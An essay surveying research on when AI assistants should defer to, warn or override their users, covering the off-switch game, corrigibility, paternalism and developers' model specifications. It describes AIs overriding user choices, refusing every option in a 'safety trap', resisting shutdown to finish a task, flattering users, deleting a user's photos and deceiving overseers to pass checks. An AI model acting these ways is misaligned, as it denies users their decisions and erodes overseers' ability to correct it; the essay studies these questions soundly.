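The 60% in the first example is the robot's own estimate. If the action is really good only 30% of the time, the robot will still act at once when the person guesses, because it expects to gain 2, but it will lose 4 on average. Waiting would have lost 2 on average, and switching off would have lost nothing.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a confident AI can stop deferring to a person even if her answers are rarely misleading. In its example, an assistant named Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and he thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Waiting for Alice's answer has an expected value of 40.5 if the answer always reflects what she wants. But if her answer misleads him more than about 1.2% of the time, because he mishears her or she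 deceives herself, Rob expects to do better by booking without asking.

Rob may still want to hear her answer, because he can listen to it without deferring to it. If her answers mislead him 2% of the time, he would book the hotel whatever she answered.

The off-switch game was attractive because a designer who couldn't write down what people want could build an uncertain AI and let them correct it. Neth objects that if people's answers can mislead, the designer has to give the AI sensible starting beliefs about their preferences, which is presumably as hard as writing down what they want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result, that an AI dealing with an imperfect judge must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that the original result also depends on a single round and free human feedback.

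Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be useless. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces a reply to the off-switch game, argues for AI systems that obey a shutdown command even if their beliefs about people are badly wrong.

### Telling a slip from a preference

A robot that works with someone for longer can learn from many orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that tries to infer what the person wants. In the paper's model, the person knows how much she cares about each feature of an action, such as its speed or cost, but the robot doesn't. At every step she orders an action, which is usually a good one but sometimes a mistake. The second robot uses all her orders so far to estimate what she cares about, then takes the best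 action according to that estimate.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that has a correct model of a person and makes the best use of her orders does at least as well, on average, as a robot that always obeys. It does better if she sometimes makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants, because her orders are poorer evidence of it.

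Disobeying an order can harm a person if the robot's model leaves out something that person cares about. Suppose an assistant judges flights only by price and duration, and its user is afraid of small aircraft. He keeps ordering slower, more expensive flights on large ones. The assistant cannot represent his fear, so it treats these orders as mistakes and books him onto a small plane. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders.

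Including irrelevant features was much safer. An assistant that also considered the plane's colour would obey more often at first, because more explanations would fit each order, and would eventually learn that the colour didn't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore recommended models that are too complex over ones that are too simple.

Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether preferences it can represent would explain each one. If too many orders can't be explained this way, it assumes its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot outperformed the one without the check when features were missing, and did as well when none were. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but for now should err on the side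 of obedience.

All this concerns people who know what they want and make random slips, whereas a false belief produces the same mistake every time. If the farmer always asks for wells on the western slope because her map is wrong, a robot that learns only from her orders will become more certain that she likes the western slope. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the related point that a person and an AI with identical tastes can still choose differently if their beliefs differ. To find such a mistake, the robot needs evidence about the map, and it can usually then show her that evidence.

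### When a question is worth the interruption

Recent work on AI assistants treats a question as something to buy only if the answer is worth the price. In *Value of Information* (2026), the assistant calculates, for every question it might ask:

net value = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking

It asks the question with the highest net value, then recalculates, and acts once no question is worth more than it costs.

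Suppose the man who asked for a flight to Vienna has an assistant that knows his conference has moved to Hamburg. The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance he would want to go to Hamburg instead and a 20% chance he would keep the flight to Vienna and visit his sister there. The right city is worth 100 to him and the wrong one nothing. Booking Hamburg without asking is therefore worth 80 on average, and asking first would raise that to 100, a gain of 20. The assistant also has no idea whether he prefers a window or an aisle seat, but the right seat is worth only 4, so asking would add just 2 on average. If each interruption subtracts 5, the assistant should ask about the city and guess the seat.

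An assistant that only tried to reduce its uncertainty would ask about the seat first, because it is less sure of that answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares this approach, in a variant that looks for the most informative question, with its own method, REVOIR, which asks only when asking, even with its drawbacks, is worth more than acting immediately.

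The question about the city also has to include the news. If the assistant asks only "Are you sure you want Vienna?", he will say yes, because he thinks the conference is there. People can answer questions about their tastes and plans, but when asked about a fact they don't know, they can only guess. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites research that separates an assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in its own predictions. Asking the user mainly helps with the first kind.

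Often the assistant can search for the answer instead of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* considers several tasks that all need one person's attention. A search takes the assistant's time but leaves the person free to help with something else, and each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If the assistant asks, it can do other work while it waits. The paper also cites a finding that the value of an answer depends on when it arrives. For example, asking which city the person meant is of little use once the assistant has bought a nonrefundable ticket.

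People will answer only so many questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training assistants on requests that leave out some information, so that the assistants learn to recover the details that matter without requiring more effort than the user chooses to give.

How easily a person can undo an action also affects whether to ask. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a user whose agent, Claude Cowork, was tidying a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared. If the agent had moved the files to a holding folder, a mistake would have taken a few minutes to fix. Suppose the off-switch example had an undo button that reduced the loss from a bad action from 10 to 1. Acting at once would then be worth 5.6, and asking a perfect judge first would add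 only 0.4, compared with 4 without the button.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives similar advice. As agents take on longer tasks, nobody can approve every step, so it recommends using an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to determine when a human should decide.

### The man at the bridge

So far, a person's answer has counted only as evidence about what is good for her. She may also have a right to decide, even when she is probably wrong. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

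Mill's answer changed if there was only a danger that the bridge would collapse. Mill thought others should then warn the man and let him go, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children, delirious people, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The traveller's assistant is certain where the conference is but unsure what he wants to do about the move, and it has time to ask. By Mill's standard, it should tell him about the move. Few assistants are in the position of the bystander at the bridge, since a message takes a second to send. An exception might be a transfer of someone's savings to an account that her bank has just confirmed belongs to a fraudster, if the payment is due to leave at three in the morning while she is asleep. The assistant could then hold the payment just until she wakes and it can warn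 her.

Mill was writing about force, and an assistant can decline a request without forcing anyone. A man whose assistant won't book a ticket to Vienna can still buy it himself. If the assistant books Hamburg instead, it has spent his money on a choice he didn't make. But declining can seriously restrict someone who has no other way to get the thing done.

### Mistakes and values

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which protects people from harmful choices that are not sufficiently voluntary, from hard paternalism, which protects competent adults from harmful choices they make freely and knowingly. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg accepted the first but rejected the second, at least as a reason for criminal laws.

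In Feinberg's account, a choice can be less than fully voluntary because of coercion, a relevant factual mistake, an emotional state that makes it hard to think clearly, faulty reasoning or carelessness. The choice has to be more voluntary when the possible harm is worse or can't be reversed, so a whim is enough for ordering an odd lunch but not for having surgery.

Fred asks for the wrong box because he has a false belief about where the diamond is, so a soft paternalist could step in. That justification is missing when a person's reflective preferences differ because reflection would change their values. Arneson describes young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older people tend to regret it. Their older selves will care more about health and less about style. Feinberg's view gives no soft paternalist reason to stop them, because the choice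 belongs to the present self, whatever the future self will think of it.

An assistant that supplies a missing fact, or briefly stops an action that rests on a false belief, is acting on the user's informed preference. But if it cancels an order because it predicts that the user would have different values after years of thought, it is practising hard paternalism, even if the prediction is right.

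When nobody can tell which kind of case it is, a pause to find out may be justified. Feinberg's formula, quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980), permits temporary intervention for that purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man at Mill's damaged bridge who can't understand the warning because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist may hold him back long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage.

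However, *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) points out that a compulsory waiting period delays people who have already thought carefully as well as those who haven't. An assistant that asks "Are you sure?" before every purchase causes the same problem on a smaller scale. It can reduce the burden by asking only when it has specific evidence of a mistake, and by accepting the person's answer.

Arneson rejects Feinberg's absolute ban on hard paternalism. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts interferes with their lives much less than a government that dictates their religion, and it may save them from terrible injuries. He argues that a right against interference, like other rights, can give way when the interference is slight and the harm it prevents is enormous. This is a serious objection to a flat ban, but it gives an ordinary AI assistant little licence to override a user. The assistant's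 evidence that a competent user is about to ruin his life is rarely as good as the evidence for seat belts, and no legislature has approved its judgement. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats as an open question when an AI may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of long-term flourishing.

### After the warning

Yudkowsky advises human helpers to extrapolate no further than the other person would readily agree. This advice is hard to apply when Fred hears why the diamond is probably in box B and says he still wants box A. He might understand and have his own reasons, or he might not believe the explanation. If he doesn't believe it, he is still acting on a factual mistake, so soft paternalism might allow the helper to keep resisting.

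Under Yudkowsky's rule, the helper follows Fred's answer, whatever it is. This will sometimes leave Fred with an empty box, but it protects him when the helper is wrong. A helper that overruled everyone who didn't believe it would do so most confidently when it couldn't see its own mistake.

Yudkowsky recognised exceptions, such as parents and children, as well as genies. Suppose a genie explains to Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back and obey. Yudkowsky saw little moral distinction "between murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet" if the genie grants the wish and it kills Fred. Refusing the wish fits what Mill said about the bridge, since Fred presumably doesn't want to die, but refusing doesn't entitle the genie to grant a different wish that it prefers.

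Yudkowsky similarly holds that a distant self's prohibitions should count for more than its commands. Applied to one person, this view would let an agent hold off deleting a man's family photos on a fairly weak forecast that he would regret it, but would require a much stronger forecast before the agent rearranged them to suit a taste he might acquire in ten years.

"Stop" deserves this extra weight only when stopping has little downside and leaves the other options open. Hornig (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, models a person who gives instructions to a better-informed assistant that can refuse them to prevent harm. The assistant can end up in a "safety trap", where it avoids harm indefinitely but never reaches the person's goal. For example, if a farmer's assistant rejects every drilling site because it isn't certain about any of them, the farmer will have no water all summer.

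*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) illustrates one of its levels of disobedience with a bolder example, in which a writing assistant corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. Yudkowsky's rule for friends would forbid this. The assistant could leave the text alone and raise the point again before the user signs, when he may have a new reason to consider it. A silent correction would be worse than a disputed one, because he would sign the document without knowing that its text had changed.

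### Nearly always right

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* generally recommends that an AI warn its user rather than act on a predicted change of mind. It also describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which an AI almost always understands its user correctly but occasionally gets something very wrong, and the user has stopped checking. People may be tempted to skip the check when the AI is right 99% of the time, even though the stakes might require 99.999999%.

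An AI that handles 100 requests a day and is right 99% of the time makes about one mistake a day, which keeps people alert. If it is right 99.99% of the time, it makes one about every 100 days. At Arbital's higher figure, it would make one about every 2,700 years.

Improving an assistant can therefore lead to more uncaught mistakes for a while. Suppose an assistant misjudges one request in 50 and its user catches 90% of the mistakes, so two requests in 1,000 go wrong. If the assistant improves until it misjudges only one in 200, but the user relaxes and catches only 10% of the mistakes, then 4.5 in 1,000 go wrong. These figures are invented, but the testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands also became less likely to refuse a dangerous one as the session went on.

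The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements once agents have shown they are reliable. That is sensible, but it takes a long time to show that mistakes are rare. To be 95% confident that an agent errs less than once in 10,000 actions, a company would need to watch it complete about 30,000 actions without an error, on tasks like those it will face later. The company would also need someone who could recognise an error, which is hardest for choices that users can't judge.

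*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that a user who has the final say on whether to use an AI's output does not necessarily control the action it carries out. It cites evidence that people rely less blindly on AI advice when a system makes them examine it first. This examination takes effort, so it is best kept for the few decisions that would be hard to reverse.

### When a warning manipulates

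A warning can also take over a person's decision, even though it seems more respectful than acting on a guess about their better judgement. Arneson imagines somebody who exaggerates the health risks of smoking to stop a woman, Sally, from smoking. Nobody prevents her from buying cigarettes, but the exaggeration replaces her own weighing of pleasure against health with the judgement of the person who misled her.

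A warning can steer a person without containing anything false. Suppose strikes are equally likely at the airports in Vienna and Hamburg, and the assistant thinks its user should go to Hamburg. If it mentions only the strikes in Vienna, he will overestimate the difference between the two. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the effects of framing are predictable across large groups, so a designer can steer people towards what the designer considers good for them while leaving all their options open. It proposes that AI systems instead ask open questions that help people reach their own judgements.

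Questions can also steer a person's decisions. Arbital gives an extreme example, in which an AI works out that a vastly more intelligent version of its user would want to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, and asks whether he would like to check that argument. Looking at the spiral to check might itself change his mind. In an ordinary case, the assistant might write a thousand versions of a warning and send the one most likely to make the user cancel the flight. If it would send an equally alarming message whether the risk was 2% or 60%, he learns nothing about the risk from the message.

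The same persuasive skill can correct false beliefs. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether AI assistants support users' control over their own lives, counts correcting misinformation as a form of support, even when it means contradicting the user. It cites research in which language models substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, though many had considered such beliefs almost impossible to change. A user who can't check the facts may find it hard to tell whether an assistant is correcting them or misleading them.

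Mill's example of an acceptable warning was a label on a bottle of poison. He wrote that the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what is in it, but that requiring a doctor's certificate from every buyer would make the poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get. The label is true, brief and the same for every buyer, whatever the seller hopes they will do.

An assistant can't give every user the same message, but developers can choose how to score its warnings. If they count how many users change their minds, training will favour whatever pressure changes minds. They could instead ask users afterwards how likely the harm was and what the alternatives were, and compare the answers with the evidence. A warning would then count as a success if a man understood that his conference had moved from Vienna, even if he flew there anyway.

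## The case for keeping instructions first

An assistant that knew a woman well might predict correctly, nine times in ten, what she would decide after learning the facts and thinking the matter through. Asking her would begin to look like a formality. Several alignment researchers still want such an assistant to follow her instructions, and to let her correct it or switch it off, even when it predicts that she is making a mistake. They reason roughly as follows:

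1. An AI's picture of what a person would want on reflection may be wrong.
2. The error may be hard to see, for the AI as well as for the person.
3. An AI that acts on a wrong picture will repeat the mistake, and may treat attempts to correct it as mistakes too.
4. An AI that follows instructions and accepts correction lets people stop it, find the error and fix it.
5. So until people can check an AI's picture of their reflective preferences, it should follow their instructions and accept their corrections, even when it predicts that they would want something else on reflection.

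Some evidence already supports the first premise. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debates did not make its judgements more accurate, although they helped people with a similar mix of beliefs. The second premise is plausible because nobody observes a reflective preference. A farmer whose assistant is wrong about where the water is will find out when the well is dry, but she may never find out that it was wrong about what she would want after a month's thought, because she never does the thinking. On the third premise, Neth's hotel-booking assistant would ignore Alice's answer once it expected her answers to mislead it often enough.

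An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the fourth. Suppose an assistant makes 50 decisions for a user by acting on its picture of her. If the picture is right, each decision leaves her 10 better off than if the assistant had done what she asked. There is a 10% chance that the picture is wrong in a way that affects every decision, and then each one leaves her 100 worse off. If nobody corrects the assistant, she can expect to lose 50 × (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10) = 50 in total. If she notices the error after five decisions and somebody fixes it, so that the other 45 go well, she can expect to gain 445.

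Strict obedience would gain her nothing in this example, so she does best with an assistant that acts on its predictions but accepts correction. The argument therefore supports correction more directly than it supports obedience. But obedience makes errors easier to notice. If she asks for Vienna and gets a ticket to Hamburg, she can see that the assistant departed from her request, but not whether it acted on information she lacked or malfunctioned. If it often departs for good reasons, she will stop treating a departure as a warning sign. Each decision before she notices the error lowers her expected gain by 11, and after 45 decisions almost none of that gain is left.

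Some errors also do harm before anyone can fix them. If the first wrong decision cost 5,000, correcting the assistant immediately would still leave her slightly worse off, on average, than if it had followed instructions. The case for putting instructions first is therefore strongest when mistakes are irreversible or slow to show, and fairly weak when the user would notice the mistake that evening and could undo it.

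### Do what I mean, and check

The researcher Seth Herd applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he argued that developers would do better to make an early AGI follow instructions than to give it human values and let it act on them. He called his approach "do what I mean and check".

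Herd's model for an AI that puts instructions first is a good employee. When asked to prepare a report for the first time, the employee repeats back which report it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. When told to sell more of one product, they don't take customers from another of the company's products. Even if they are quite certain that their boss, deep down, wants a holiday, they don't arrange a month's cover without asking.

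The employee may be right about the holiday, but Herd argues that the boss would probably dislike having the decision made for them, even if it fulfilled a deep wish. He also wanted an AI to consult people before committing to a large plan, because each plan closes off different options. An employee who spends the whole budget on a European office may have picked a good city, but the boss can no longer compare it with the alternatives.

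An AI that puts instructions first has to learn what people usually mean by their words, which is easier than learning what they would want on reflection. It also doesn't need to know what people should want in the distant future, because they can decide that later with its help.

Herd described how people could use such an AI to improve its own alignment. They would instruct it to tell the truth, ask how it would interpret various commands, and have it predict the consequences of anything important and check with them before acting. If they didn't like the answers, they could shut it down and change it. They would repeat this as the AI became more capable, so a system that was only roughly aligned at first could become better aligned.

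The procedure needs time, and Herd expected months or years between near-human and superhuman AI. The procedure also needs honest answers, but "Tell me the truth" is itself an instruction, so an AI that doesn't follow instructions may not follow that one. The AI guarding the diamond could pass many of these checks by giving the answers people expected to hear. Herd accepted that a deceptive AI would defeat the method and wanted researchers to examine the AI's internal workings as well. He also thought that pausing AGI development would probably be wiser than building AGI on this plan.

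### How much error each approach can survive

Carlsmith has argued that following instructions leaves more room for error. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* uses two terms from Yudkowsky. A sovereign AI wants exactly what people would want after extrapolation, so they could safely let it run even if they couldn't stop it. A corrigible AI doesn't want exactly what people want, but it doesn't seize control.

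A sovereign AI would accept no correction, so its goals have to be almost perfect. Carlsmith granted, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent AI pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as it could would produce a world with hardly any value for people. A corrigible AI can have odd or mistaken motives as long as it turns down opportunities to resist shutdown or take power in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compared this with image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses.

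An AI that puts instructions first would check whether each action follows them, rather than try to follow as many instructions as possible over time. Similarly, a man who refuses on principle to lie won't tell one lie today to avoid telling five next week. If somebody told the AI to shut down, it would shut down, even though it would then follow no more instructions. It could still pursue a long-term result when told to. If asked to increase a company's profits over five years without breaking the law, it would plan for five years and obey the law, because the instruction includes both.

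Suppose the farmer's assistant has a slightly wrong idea of what she values and proposes a poor site. As long as it stops when she tells it to, its mistakes do limited damage. But if it stops only when it predicts that she would, on reflection, want it to, it relies on the same wrong idea to decide whether to obey her, so the error that led to the poor proposal may also keep it from stopping.

Carlsmith didn't think this made the project safe. Rules will get in the way of an AI working hard towards a result, and it may look for the nearest harmful option they don't exclude. Strange motives also make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He called it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to reject opportunities for power, and wanted people to move beyond this quickly. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, but was speaking for himself.

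His comparison supports instruction-following over a sovereign AI. It is a much weaker argument against a flight-booking assistant that acts on the traveller's informed preference, tells him what it did and lets him cancel.

### Fetching coffee and accepting correction

Herd later became less confident that instruction-following would be easy, but more confident that developers would try it. His *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* describes four difficulties that would remain even if the training basically worked.

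An AI whose goal is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to stop anybody from changing that instruction. If somebody asks it for coffee and then tries to switch it off, the coffee won't arrive unless it resists. Making the AI care more about following its next instruction wouldn't remove the reason to resist, because an AI that has been shut down can't follow that instruction either. Herd tentatively proposed ranking the AI's goals: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the latest one. He thought this looked uncomfortably like a clumsy hack, but noted that existing models handle several ranked goals fairly well. Carlsmith's approach would avoid the problem if it worked, because an AI that considers only whether its present action is obedient has no reason to protect its future obedience.

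Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defined corrigibility without reference to any task. In their definition, a corrigible AI tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' efforts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as the off switch breaks, the AI tends to repair the measure or at least tell them. It also preserves their ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

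An AI can do what someone means without being corrigible in this sense. The farmer's assistant might understand every request but never mention that its off switch is broken, because she didn't ask. Another assistant might often misread her requests but report its faults and stop when told. She could improve the second assistant's understanding, but the first gives her no warning that she might be unable to stop it.

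Max Harms, another alignment researcher, proposes training an AI only for corrigibility, an approach he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). The AI's sole target would be keeping people able to correct it, which is separate from doing what they mean. Herd thought this was probably a better target than instruction-following, because the AI would have no other goal, such as fetching coffee, to defend against correction. He doubted that developers would adopt it, since they already train models to follow instructions and would have to change course.

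CAST would avoid a second difficulty, which comes from training a model toward several goals at once. Developers reward models for following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. An AI with a memory may reason about how these goals fit together and remember its conclusions, which in effect changes its goals. Herd expected the result to be hard to predict when the starting goals conflict.

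Neither approach settles whom an AI should obey. An AI needs a way to recognise its principal, resist impostors and handle conflicting orders from a group. People can also "jailbreak" language models by writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Training a model to be more obedient may make it more obedient to these people too.

People can still give bad instructions. Herd listed foolish, malicious and accidentally catastrophic ones, and thought the danger would grow as more people controlled powerful AIs. To prevent accidents, he suggested having the AI predict the likely results of a major request before carrying it out. That would help Fred, who would change his mind on hearing where the diamond was, but it wouldn't stop a user who intended the harm. A commenter argued that an AI can't handle such requests without weighing the consequences for other people, so it needs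 a good grasp of human values anyway. Herd agreed that developers might mix the two approaches, and he hoped to use instruction-following AI to work out how to give later systems good values.

### What it costs to respect mistakes

In an exchange with Christiano about short-term preferences, Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes may serve them badly in the long run. Christiano had suggested that people with aligned AIs could keep roughly their share of influence over the future by copying the strategies of unaligned AIs. Wei Dai replied that people make all kinds of mistakes compared with an ideal strategist, so an AI that respected those mistakes would do much worse than one that correctly understood its user's goals and planned for them with superhuman skill. He added that the gap would be larger if unaligned AIs exploited the mistakes.

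Even a small disadvantage compounds. If a user lost 2% of her relative position every year because her AI respected her mistakes, she would lose about half of it in 34 years. Warning her wouldn't always help, because one of the mistakes Wei Dai had in mind was failing to understand a complex strategy. The user might reject the best plan because she couldn't follow even an accurate explanation of it.

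Christiano replied that he didn't want an AI to defer to its user on every detail. By a short-term preference he meant something more like making the user money through a company while ensuring that she stayed in control of it and its profits, or acquiring flexible influence that she could use as she liked, rather than an order such as "start a car company, I hear those are profitable". An AI could serve such a preference even if it disagreed with her about car companies.

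Christiano added that "staying in control" has to mean what she would count as control on reflection. Suppose the AI has arranged the company's contracts so that dismissing it would bankrupt her. She signs every document and feels in charge. If the AI aimed only to satisfy her present judgement, that feeling would be enough. He applied the same standard to being well informed and to shutting an AI down.

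This answers the objection that a corrigible AI must copy its user's errors, but it brings back part of the problem that correction was meant to solve. The AI now needs an accurate picture of the user's reflective preferences to know what would leave her in control. Wei Dai's doubts about predicting how someone would deliberate apply here too, and he added that the AI might even model the wrong person. It could learn that she currently wants to be able to correct it but wrongly conclude that she would give this up on reflection.

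Christiano conceded that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and that nobody has a clear definition of "the right thing". He said this was the main way he expected the project to fail, so he allowed that designers might enforce correction in every case. He also shared some of Wei Dai's worry that users might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

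Wei Dai's argument also has a limit, which he set himself by comparing the obedient AI with one that *correctly* understands its user's goals. The comparison doesn't support an AI that is merely confident it understands them. He didn't give up the claim that obedience and long-term success conflict, but recognised that he had misread what Christiano meant by "corrigible".

The drawback Wei Dai described is small for an ordinary booking or a well, because the AI can correct the user's mistake in a sentence or two. The farmer lost very little when her assistant warned her instead of deciding for her. The drawback grows when the AI's reasons are too long or strange to explain. In those cases, a person would also find it hardest to notice that the AI had misunderstood her, so the arguments on both sides are at their strongest. An AI could still obey a literal shutdown command in these cases without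 working out what shutdown would mean to her on reflection.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a new version organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI wants models to serve what people value, within its safety boundaries and subject to human oversight. It treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value.

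The new Spec also covers requests that look mistaken, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI rejects two ways of handling such requests. One is to follow instructions only literally or seek immediate approval, because the model then doesn't use its abilities in the cases its users failed to anticipate, where they need it most. The other is to decide privately what somebody "really" wants, because the model then replaces their judgement with its own and risks paternalism.

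The model should instead consider how a user might respond to relevant information, an overlooked consequence or a chance to think. If a user may later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can raise this and help them reflect, but it shouldn't act as if they had already changed their mind just because it expects them to. For the traveller, this presumably means telling him about Hamburg, and booking Vienna if he still wants to go there. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from the company itself.

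The user therefore makes the final decision about the email, but only within limits that other people set. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI calls this ranking a chain of command. Even a well-informed user can't override a hard safety rule by insisting.

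OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written seven months before the reorganisation, explains the ranking. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for an enormous number of people. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it and mention the heavy regulation, without first asking the user to justify the business. A difference between the user's values and the model's isn't by itself evidence of a mistake.

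The October version adds a section on oversight. According to Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that it should flag any disagreement with a decision. A model that thinks its overseers are wrong can therefore tell them so, but it can't act as if they had agreed.

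Mowshowitz welcomed this section but complained that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case because it can usually wait. Suppose instead that a woman tells her assistant in the evening to submit her resignation before a midnight deadline, then goes to sleep. At eleven, the assistant learns that her employer has just offered her the transfer she wanted, but it can't reach her. Submitting the letter follows her instruction, while holding it back relies on a prediction that she would change her mind. The principle that she should decide doesn't help much here, because the assistant can't ask her before the deadline.

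### Reasons instead of rules

Anthropic describes its intentions for Claude in a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a new version in January, with a thorough explanation of the reasons behind it. According to the preface of *Claude's Constitution*, the document is the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and the company aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. Anthropic therefore has the final say over what the model should be like, much as OpenAI does with the Model Spec.

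Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Anyone with the transcript can easily check whether a model followed a rule such as "raise the concern, then let the user decide." An explanation of why users should make their own decisions can guide a model in a case no rule covers, such as the resignation letter. But an outsider then has to judge whether the model applied the reason well, which is harder than checking for a warning.

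A developer that relies on training an AI's character can still put instructions first. Carlsmith compared non-consequentialist instruction-following to acting from a virtue of obedience, and an AI with that virtue would do as it was told without a rule for each case. How much a model defers to a mistaken user depends on which virtues its developer trains into it and which of them takes priority when they conflict.

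### Whether models comply

Neither company believes that its models always behave as it intends. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals. OpenAI gave four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the Spec, may accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and can't cover every situation. A model may also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then act differently in new circumstances.

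OpenAI has published a set of tests, the Model Spec Evals, which tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few scenarios each. The company reports that successive models have improved broadly, and thinks most of the improvement is genuine. A small part arises because it measured older models against policies written after their release. These results predate the October version, so they don't show how well models follow its passage on reflection. A few scenarios per statement also can't show how a model handles the many kinds of mistakes users make.

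Outside researchers have also begun to check whether models follow their developers' published specifications. *SpecEval* (2025) presents what it calls the first systematic audit of this kind. To show why outside checks matter, it cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree, contrary to OpenAI's specification. OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different feedback signals. A sycophantic model is especially unlikely to tell users that their requests rest on a mistake.

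The experiments with patients and programmers measured part of the behaviour OpenAI now asks for, though they weren't designed to test either company's document. GPT-5, for example, often went along with patients' original questions even after Sambara and colleagues had pointed out the false assumptions in them. Newer models may do better, but somebody would have to repeat the test to find out.

A fuller test would measure warnings and obedience separately. Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 harmless requests that rest on mistakes, and has each user repeat the request after any warning. The researcher could count how often the model warns the user and how often it does what the user finally asks. A model that always obeys without warning would score 0 for warnings and 100 for obedience, while one that always warns and then overrides the user's decision would score the reverse. Averaging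 the two scores would give both models 50, although they have opposite faults.

Developers have also seen models act in unintended ways. An October 2026 report listed on Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes examples from evaluations and internal use of Claude.
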